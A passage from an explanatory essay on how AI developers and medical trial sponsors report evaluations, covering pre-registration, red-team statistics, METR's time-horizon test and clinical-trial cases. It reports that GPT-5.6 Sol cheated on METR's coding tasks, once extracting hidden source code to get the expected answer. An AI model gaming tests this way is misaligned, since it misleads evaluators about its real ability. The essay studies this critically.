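| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The results section counts 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Eight of the 23 were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which include the last three rows of the table. Individual evaluations did worse than the reports combined. The best-reported evaluation for o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

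Two of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans had answered a harder version of the virology test.

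The second case concerns o3, which scored 59% on the virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI's choice looks innocent, since it stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

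Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to assess. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) filled in a reporting template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. They had nothing to enter under safety evaluations or third-party risk assessments.

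Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the STREAM audit for 2026 reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and parts of the Opus 5 card fit that impression. For a test in which the model designs RNA sequences, Anthropic gives the number of attempts and the time limit, and describes the 57 people the model was compared with. For each test, it also sets a score above which it considers the result notable.

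Opus 5 reached that level on every automated biology test except one, which was about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It matched or slightly beat Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on many of the tests. Anthropic still judged it less capable than Mythos 5, partly because of how the two models did when planning a protein-design campaign by themselves. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, and delivered 17 designs in one and none in the other.

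Those runs may reveal a real weakness, but there were only three, and the released model may do better than the early version. They mattered more because Anthropic had skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials for Opus 5, which it judged no more capable than Mythos 5. If Anthropic had stated in advance which results would change its conclusion, readers could tell whether it gave the three runs more weight because of how they came out.

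### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide which runs count. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes 50% of the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

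Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
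| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers drop the cheating runs (6 of 10), and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two.

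If Sol had been unable to cheat, it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as failures therefore gives a low estimate of its honest ability, and counting them as successes gives a high one. Dropping them assumes that Sol would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is very wide.

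METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. Publishing only the 11.3-hour estimate would have followed its usual method and given the most reassuring number. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

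The right way to score cheating depends on which danger the evaluation is testing for. A model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research, so it is sensible to score the attempt as a failure. In a test of hacking skill, breaking into the scoring system may demonstrate the ability the evaluators are looking for.

### What a clean red-team result permits

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5% gives

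*highest failure rate compatible with a clean result ≈ 3 / n*

at 95% confidence. With 520 clean trials, the number of prompts in a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. A model at that limit would fail about 5,700 times in a million similar requests.

| Clean trials | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 1,000 fails | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 10,000 fails |
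|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% | 37% |

Kaur uses such calculations to argue that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless go too far. Suppose an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe by about 14. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result raises those odds by only about 3%. A clean result on a benchmark of this size is therefore almost no evidence of safety against rare but catastrophic failures.

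The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt. If the 520 prompts are ten versions each of 52 ideas, and the model's responses to versions of the same idea are slightly correlated (0.1), the prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit then rises to roughly 1.1%. Similarly, a hundred messages from an expert who adjusts each one to the last reply count as only one trial, because the messages are not independent.

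That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose an expert's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. But if the campaign would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Readers therefore need to know both how often an attack succeeds and how often it would succeed against an acceptable model.

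The limit applies only to the kinds of case the testers sampled. A clean result on English prompts about explosives doesn't show how the model would respond to prompts in another language or about computer viruses. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers.

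Reports often lack the numbers needed for this calculation. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an older model, gave at least one harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

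### Anthropic's test for a doubling of its own pace

Anthropic supplies the result, the comparator and most of the evidence for one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI.

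The comparator is the pace the company would have achieved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Version 3 of the policy described the doubling as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Using that earlier rate as a baseline has the same weakness as a historical control, because budgets and computing power have changed since then and a faster pace need not be due to AI.

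In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The difference can be large. Suppose half of a project's time goes to engineering and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI quadruples the engineers' productivity, the project takes 62.5% as long as before, which makes it only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

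One way Anthropic judges the pace of progress is with an index that combines its internal benchmark results. Opus 5 scored 162.1, above the earlier trend and nominally the highest score so far. Anthropic left it out of the acceleration calculation, which it bases only on models it counts as frontier models. Including Opus 5 would probably have changed little, because Mythos 5 had scored 161.3. Anthropic sees no further acceleration but calls the picture inconclusive.

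The other way is a set of internal measures, including staff productivity estimates, but the company publishes only a limited amount of this data "for competitive reasons". It says that AI speeds up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering, but has not doubled the overall pace. Outsiders can't check that claim, because the company estimates both of the numbers being compared and withholds most of the data. The claim may well be right, and staff estimates could even overstate AI's help, as those of the developers in METR's first experiment did.

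Anthropic used to have a more objective test, in which failing a set of research tasks gave the company confidence that a model was below the threshold. Opus 5 beats the top human level on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer show that it is below the threshold, and Anthropic has stopped relying on them. The most important evidence is now its staff's experience that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them. In February 2026, when Anthropic assessed an earlier model against an earlier version of the threshold, it admitted that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

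### Why developers withhold details

Security is the main reason to leave things out. An attacker could learn from a sample question about making a virus more dangerous, or from the exact prompts that drew out the best answers. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company promises to publish information about evaluations while taking care to minimise such hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. Developers may also worry that later models will be trained on published questions, which would spoil the test.

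These reasons don't explain everything that was missing in 2025. A confidence interval or the average score of human experts wouldn't help an attacker. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 biology study, and that publishing a single question poses little risk to later tests.

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Reports that do this receive credit under STREAM. SecureBio, which assesses models for developers, doesn't let them redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. If SecureBio itself withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

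## Does pre-registration prevent these practices?

In a pre-registration, researchers record the comparison, outcomes and analysis, with a time stamp, before they know the results. One part of this record is a decision rule written before the tests, which the Opus 5 system card lacked. Researchers can still pick out a favourable result afterwards, but anyone who reads the record can catch them.

Pre-registration is a good defence against post hoc outcomes and subgroups, a partial defence against unequal periods, and a poor defence against weak comparators.

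### What a registration has to fix

| Practice | What researchers must fix in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arms recruited over different periods | When each arm opens and closes, and whether the analysis will use non-concurrent controls | The plan can openly include poor historical controls |
| Benefits and harms counted over different periods | The closing date for every outcome | The people who set the date may have seen early results |
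| Weak comparator | The drug, its dose and schedule, and which patients may join | The registered comparator can still be weak |
| Switched outcome | The domain, measurement, metric, summary and time point | The authors can report something else and hope that nobody checks |
| Favourable subgroup | The subgroups, their cut-points, the predicted direction and the number of tests | A long list of subgroups still offers many chances |
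| Flexible analysis | The statistical model, the exclusions and the treatment of missing data | A vague plan can fit several analyses |

The makers of the rival antipsychotics could have registered every dose in advance, and each maker's trials could still have favored its own drug. But public registration lets outside doctors object to a dose before the trial begins, while the sponsor can still change it.

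Registry entries are often too short to specify everything in the table in advance. The World Health Organization's standard entry covers the treatments, the start of recruitment and the outcomes. Researchers usually describe the subgroups and the analysis in the protocol and a separate statistical analysis plan, so readers need those documents too.

A plan also needs someone to enforce it. InterMune had a protocol for its interferon trial but still advertised a subgroup it had defined after seeing the data on deaths. People could later use the protocol to see how many planned outcomes had failed.

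### How registration became a requirement

A 1997 US law called for a public registry of trials for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In September 2004, the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish trials begun after 1 July 2005 only if registered before the first patient joined. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, reported that the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those months.

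In 2007, a second American law extended compulsory registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post results, generally within a year of finishing. Sponsors have until 21 days after the first patient joins to register, but the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, has called since 2008 for registration before the first patient joins.

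The 2025 versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT (the guideline for trial protocols) each added a section on open science, under which researchers should state where readers can find the registration, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Under CONSORT, they should also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including outcomes or analyses that they had not pre-specified. CONSORT also covers the dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms, so VIGOR would have had to state its two closing dates. Under SPIRIT, researchers should explain their choice of comparator, but a poor explanation can still satisfy the checklist.

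### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had begun. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

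But this comparison uses historical controls, so other changes over time could explain the difference. Heart care improved greatly between the 1970s and the 2000s. Patients in both arms of a later trial were more likely to be taking effective drugs already, which left less for a new treatment to prevent. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Either trend would reduce the number of successful trials even without registration.

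Kaplan and Irvin also found that the share of trials using a placebo did not change, so stronger comparators are not an obvious cause of the drop in the success rate. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to make that outcome the primary one, the success rate would have been at least 48%, close to the earlier 57%. This fits the idea that researchers before 2000 had sometimes chosen the primary outcome late, but doesn't prove it.

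*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) avoids the time trend by comparing 1,122 trials that were all published in December 2012. Registered trials reported positive findings 0.87 times as often as unregistered ones (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). Researchers chose whether to register, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, this 13% reduction is far smaller than the fall from 57% to 8%, which suggests that registration explains only part of that fall.

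### Outcomes switched despite registration

Registration can't have its full effect if nobody compares the report with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its pre-trial protocol, or against its registry entry if that protocol wasn't public. They accepted any change that the trial's authors had declared.

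Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that the team thought needed correcting. On average, a trial's report correctly gave 76% of its registered primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines, under which authors should explain such changes.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the letters about trials in their journal but objected to COMPare's method, arguing that registry entries can be vague or out of date and that COMPare had given them too much weight compared with the full protocols and amendments that editors see.

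The editors have a point, because researchers may have good reasons to amend a plan before they see any results, and the registry entry may not show the amendment. But authors could have explained such a change in a sentence, and COMPare would then have accepted it. COMPare counted undeclared changes but didn't measure how many altered a trial's conclusion, so the 87% shows how poorly journals enforced registration, not that 87% of the trials were misleading.

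### Accepting a paper before the results exist

In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal for review at the start of a study. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Neither the journal nor the researchers then have much reason to prefer a positive result.

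*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Some of this gap could come from what people choose to study. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original finding. But the rate was still only 50% among the 30 that tested something new. Researchers may also have used the format for riskier ideas because they knew a negative result would be published. But it is hard to believe that psychologists normally guess right 96% of the time, particularly when their studies are often too small to detect the effects they are looking for.

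### What AI evaluators are asked to do

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for AI evaluations that includes registration. Evaluators first state the evaluation's purpose and what would count as success. They then choose and justify their methods and specify the analysis. Before collecting data, they submit this plan to a time-stamped repository. At the end, they add the final report and explain every departure from the plan.

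Evaluators can publish the registration or share it only with a secure third party or review board, an option that matters for tests involving weapons. Teams that test a model repeatedly during development can specify in advance which tests they will use to track progress and which they will keep for the finished model.

A developer that followed a pre-registered protocol could no longer quietly drop a benchmark, compare its model only with weak rivals or switch to a more favorable metric. To prevent this, the protocol would have to name the benchmarks, the rival models, the harness and number of attempts for each column of the results table, and the rule for failed runs. For instance, OpenAI could have registered that every model in a row would use the same kind of harness.

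Nobody has yet shown that PREP-Eval changes what developers report. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on six cases, but five apply it retrospectively to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. They also consider it poorly suited to very short timelines and to routine evaluations with settled methods. Much of the testing before a model's launch fits both descriptions. The small and medium-sized teams the protocol is mainly meant for may find it easiest to use.

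Uplift studies also fall outside its main scope, which is tests of the AI system itself. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give 33 guidelines for such studies in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They think the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can verify it. At the lowest of their four levels, researchers only disclose whether they registered the study. At the third, an independent party confirms that the registration is complete and that its time stamp precedes data collection. COMPare's results suggest that disclosure alone would achieve little.

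Official guidance has been more cautious. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and its practices are voluntary. The announcement doesn't mention pre-registration.

In July 2026, ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its glossary describes pre-registration as best practice and defines it as approving the experiments and draft reports before starting to set up the model for testing. But the steps the guide sets out for evaluators don't include pre-registration.

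As another safeguard, evaluators divide the questions into a handful for exploring, a larger set for adjusting prompts and settings, and a final set that they don't look at until they finish adjusting. They also record which settings they tried and discarded. The final set works somewhat like a new group of patients, because nobody has chosen the settings to suit it.

The drawback is that the final test is smaller. The guidance suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final set as a starting point, which would be 40 to 59 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. If a model got about half of them right, its score would have a typical chance error of 7 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 on the full test.

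### Why the 0.0% figure shows so little

Reuel and colleagues report finding no link to a pre-registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their audit. This doesn't show that nobody in AI registers evaluations, because the published material they collected was unlikely to include such a link.

The audit draws on automatically generated benchmark descriptions, a results database and model catalogues. The paper lists the fields taken from the first two sources, and none records a registration. It concentrates on what is likely to appear in published artefacts and leaves commitments made before a run to other systems, such as registries. An evaluator could therefore have registered a plan and still have an empty field. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, which relies on developers to fill it in voluntarily, was also at 0.0%.

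The field is also counted per benchmark, whereas a registration normally covers a single test of a model. A benchmark such as GPQA Diamond might have hundreds of test runs, some registered and some not. At least one organisation does register its evaluations. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute says it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

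Developers' own documents are better evidence that registration is uncommon, or at least not publicly visible. Carro and colleagues found very little in recent system cards from some of the largest developers about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks or whether they had run others without reporting them. A public registration would have shown both.

### Why a time stamp proves less about a model

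Registration is convincing in a drug trial because the patients haven't taken the drug yet, so the sponsor can't know which outcome will look best. An AI developer, however, has its model before the launch and can run many benchmarks in hours or days. It can test the model privately, register the plan that gave favorable results and then run the tests again.

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and the developer tries both on 20 benchmarks. The new model will lead on about ten of them by chance. If the developer then registers only those ten and repeats the tests, the new model will probably lead on most of them again. The developer would have followed its registered plan, but the results would wrongly suggest that the new model is better.

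A second drug trial would enroll new patients, so chance would affect its results independently of the first trial. When a developer repeats a benchmark, the questions that happened to suit the model still favor it. The only new source of chance is randomness in the model's answers, which the developer can reduce by choosing settings that make those answers more consistent.

Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration" and think public registration discourages it. If an oversight body or an outside reviewer can demand changes to the plan, the developer can't be sure that its private results will still apply. This should work if reviewers ask for different benchmarks, but it will work less well if they ask for minor changes and the model already has a comfortable lead.

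Developers could also keep a plan secret but publish its hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. Changing even one word of the plan would change the hash. The reporting framework that Reuel and colleagues derived from the literature mentions this option. Publishing a hash can prove that the plan existed by that day, but the developer may already have run the tests.

Third-party evaluators can more easily show that their plan came before any testing. They usually can't test a model until the developer gives them access, so they can publish the date of the plan and the date of access.

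### Registering for the next model

Researchers outside the AI companies have a related problem when they use a language model to measure something, for example by sorting thousands of texts into categories. They can reword the prompt until they get the result they want, and anyone who repeats the study with the same prompt will probably get the same result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their analysis before they can know its results. They choose their prompts and analysis using current models, register them with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and run the real analysis on the first qualifying model to be released.

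They tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models read 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and judged whether AI had written them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

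The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four developers. It counted a false effect if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. It then checked whether the same combination produced a false effect on the next model.

| Test | False effects on one model | Failed to recur on the next | Share (95% confidence interval) |
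|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |
| Prospective test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (49% to 97%) |

The last row is the part the team could not have tuned, because they registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. The seven false effects came from GPT 5.4, which was missing from the registration's list of earlier models, as Thomas and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The omission does not change the conclusion, because all five false effects on the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, also failed to recur on Grok 4.20.

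The percentages are less impressive than they look, because false effects were uncommon to begin with. In the food diary task, 24% of valid results reached the 53% threshold. Among combinations that had just produced a false effect, 27% did so again on the next model. These combinations were therefore barely more likely than average to produce a false effect, which suggests that most of these effects were luck. Only two results in that task reached 59%, the level that a one-sided test at 5% would require with 100 pairs.

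The peer reviews give clearer evidence that some prompts mislead. About 12% of valid results were false effects, but 26% of the false effects recurred on the next model. Some combinations apparently misled on more than one model, and registering for the next model would not have prevented those false effects.

The method works reasonably well even when a researcher tries to beat it. Choosing the combination with the largest false effect, or the one that had worked most often so far, still failed at least 60% of the time. A researcher could also register many combinations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate entries or by making every entry public after a set period.

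Waiting for a newer model without registering first would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher who was free to search could have found it. Registering first removes that freedom but requires a median wait of about ten days. In the food diaries, the team also created real effects by resampling the pairs, and testing the next model confirmed them about as often as repeating the test on the same model did.

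The method doesn't constrain a developer that already has the next model. It works because nobody can adjust a prompt to suit a model they can't use, but a developer that registers a plan for its own next release may have been testing that model for months. The developer also chooses which variant to release and when, so it can influence which model counts as "next". Thomas and colleagues designed the method for people who use models as instruments, and don't claim it would work for the companies that make them.

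A developer can still make a convincing commitment about models or questions it doesn't yet have. It could register how it will test a rival's next model, including the harness and the number of attempts. Or it could commit to reporting its own model's score on questions that an outside group will write after the registration. It would then be testing its model on new questions, as a clinical trial tests a drug on new patients.

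### Does registration stifle exploration?

Critics of pre-registration often argue that science depends on noticing things nobody planned to look for. The KRAS finding for panitumumab, for example, came only after the trial had finished.

Registration would not have prevented that analysis. Carro and colleagues reply that researchers may still explore and depart from the plan if they say so and explain why. Others can then use another trial to check a finding labelled as exploratory, as they did with KRAS. InterMune did harm by announcing its exploratory result as proof.

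METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an AI evaluator can keep a fixed rule even when it discovers something unexpected. METR published the estimate from its standard rule for runs in which the model cheated, alongside two alternative estimates, so readers could see which one followed its usual method.

The complaint about work is stronger, because a detailed plan takes time and evaluators with a week before a launch may prefer to spend that time testing. Carro and colleagues answer that planning saves money by revealing, for example, that a test has too few questions before anyone pays to run it. Their argument is more persuasive for an expensive uplift study than for a benchmark that takes an afternoon.

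Red-teaming needs a less detailed plan, because testers have to change their attacks as they learn how a model responds. They could register how many hours they will spend, what counts as a success and when they will stop. They would then be free to try any attack, but not to stop early because they have found nothing and a launch is close.

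## What does independent review add?

A red team can register when it will stop testing, but someone outside the team has to confirm that it kept to the plan. In a clinical trial, the outside reviewer may be a drug regulator or the trial's safety board. In an AI evaluation, it may be an organisation that tests AI models. Readers need to know who the reviewer was and what powers it had, four of which matter most.

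| Power | What the reviewer can detect | What the reviewer can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| To see the protocol before the results exist | Switched outcomes, post hoc subgroups, moved closing dates, and a weak comparator while the sponsor can still change it | Trials or runs outside the plan |
| To see all the data | Unpublished trials, missing subsets, controls from another period | A poor dose or harness that every run shared |
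| To rerun the test | Unequal harnesses, extra attempts, lucky runs | The reason two scores differ |
| To publish without permission | Nothing more, but readers learn what the reviewer found | Whatever the other three powers missed |

Drug regulators usually have the first two powers. They can reanalyse a trial's data, but repeating the trial would take new patients and several more years. Most AI evaluators can rerun a benchmark in days, but they seldom see the developer's plan or unreported runs.

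### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in print

A company that wants approval for a new drug has to report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA. The FDA also receives the protocols before the trials begin, so the company can't easily hide a failed trial or a switched primary outcome from the agency. Doctors, however, mostly learn about drugs from journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files with the published articles for 12 antidepressants. A 2022 paper with the same title, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

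| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Not positive, and published that way | 3 | 7 |
| Not positive, but published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not positive, and unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Published trials that looked positive | 48 of 51 (94%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

(One positive trial of an older drug also went unpublished. The 71% is a calculation from the 2022 counts.)

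Selective publication also made the older drugs look about a third more effective. Their average effect was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer drugs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.24.

The FDA judged two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine negative. The published article pooled them and used a different method to handle patients who had dropped out than the primary analysis had, which produced a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the primary results from the FDA's files, they found an effect of only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28). The article didn't report the two trials' negative results until the fifth page of its results section. A reviewer without the original analysis plan would have had trouble spotting the problem.

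The FDA had seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, but only the two positive ones were published in a journal. Three of the five unpublished trials also included an established antidepressant. Publishing those three would have helped readers judge whether vilazodone had failed or whether the trials could not have detected any drug's effect.

The 2008 article leaves open whether sponsors and authors failed to submit manuscripts, journals rejected them, or both, so none of this proves that a company hid its results. Doctors received the same distorted picture whatever the reason.

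The share of non-positive trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 2022 article counts 4 of 37 such trials for the older drugs, compared with 3 of 36 in the original.) Registration and the American reporting law probably helped, but this is another comparison between two periods. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made companies more careful, and the newer trials were about three times as large, which makes them harder to leave unpublished. With only four newer drugs, one company's habits can change the figures substantially. All eight badly reported trials were of desvenlafaxine or vilazodone, and none were of the two drugs approved in 2013.

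The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. This is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in the trials.

The FDA could see every trial, but that didn't correct what journals published. Researchers still had to match the FDA's published reviews to articles one at a time to find the gap between them. Enforcement of the 2007 law on posting results has also been weak. By the time of the update, sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in uncollected fines.

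### The monitoring board that objected in public

A data and safety monitoring board is a group of independent experts who can see which participants got which treatment while a trial is still running, which the company, the doctors and the participants usually can't. The board can recommend stopping the trial and can tell the company when the results are ready to analyse.

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had shown 79% efficacy in a large trial, mainly in the United States. That night, the trial's monitoring board, 11 experts appointed by the US National Institutes of Health, wrote to the company. They complained that it had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent and complete, according to the Washington Post's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021).

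The dispute had already gone on for weeks in private. The 79% efficacy figure covered cases up to 17 February, and the board had considered it unstable because experts still had to confirm many possible cases. With data up to 16 March, efficacy was 75%. The board warned that it might fall to 69% once experts had examined another 33 possible cases, and strongly recommended that the company review them.

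According to HSToday, AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from "a pre-specified interim analysis" and that a preliminary look at the fuller data had given consistent results. It promised the full analysis within 48 hours.

| Estimate | Data | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 22 March | Up to 17 February, 141 cases | 79% |
| Monitoring board's figures | Up to 16 March | 69% to 75% |
| Primary analysis, 25 March | 190 cases | 76% |
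| Journal article, December 2021 | Final primary analysis | 74.0% (65.3% to 80.5%) |
| Longer follow-up | Up to 30 July | 67.0% |

The primary analysis, which the University of Oxford (2021) also announced, had 49 more cases than the first one. Given the trial's two-to-one allocation of vaccine to placebo, the published percentages imply that efficacy among those cases was roughly 65%, low enough to reduce the overall figure by three percentage points.

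*Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine* (Falsey, Sobieszczyk and colleagues, 2021) then reported an efficacy of 74.0%. The last row, from *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine*, doesn't correct the others in the same way, because it covers several more months, during which protection may have weakened or the virus may have changed.

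AstraZeneca's defence resembles Merck's over VIGOR, and the same reply applies. The company could have kept to its planned cutoff and added that newer data pointed to a somewhat lower figure. But the correction was small. The confidence interval around the 74% includes both the original 79% and the board's worst case of 69%. Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute involved, still thought the vaccine was probably very good.

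Some scientists blamed the board. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called its behaviour extraordinary and asked what it would do to public confidence. Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology, said that boards do sometimes disagree with investigators but usually in private. This is a real drawback of public review, since people may have turned down a good vaccine because of a dispute over a few percentage points. But the board had first tried to resolve the matter privately, and that hadn't worked.

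The National Institutes of Health published the board's objection early on Tuesday, and the updated figure followed within two days. In the VIGOR case, readers of the journal waited just over five years for a correction. The chair of the monitoring committee for InterMune's interferon trial had also warned the company about its survival claim, but no government agency made his warning public before the press release went out.

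### Rerunning a developer's test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model, using a lot of computation, had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. The two tests may have differed in the harness, the amount of computation, the set of problems and the model itself. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for lower cost and everyday use.

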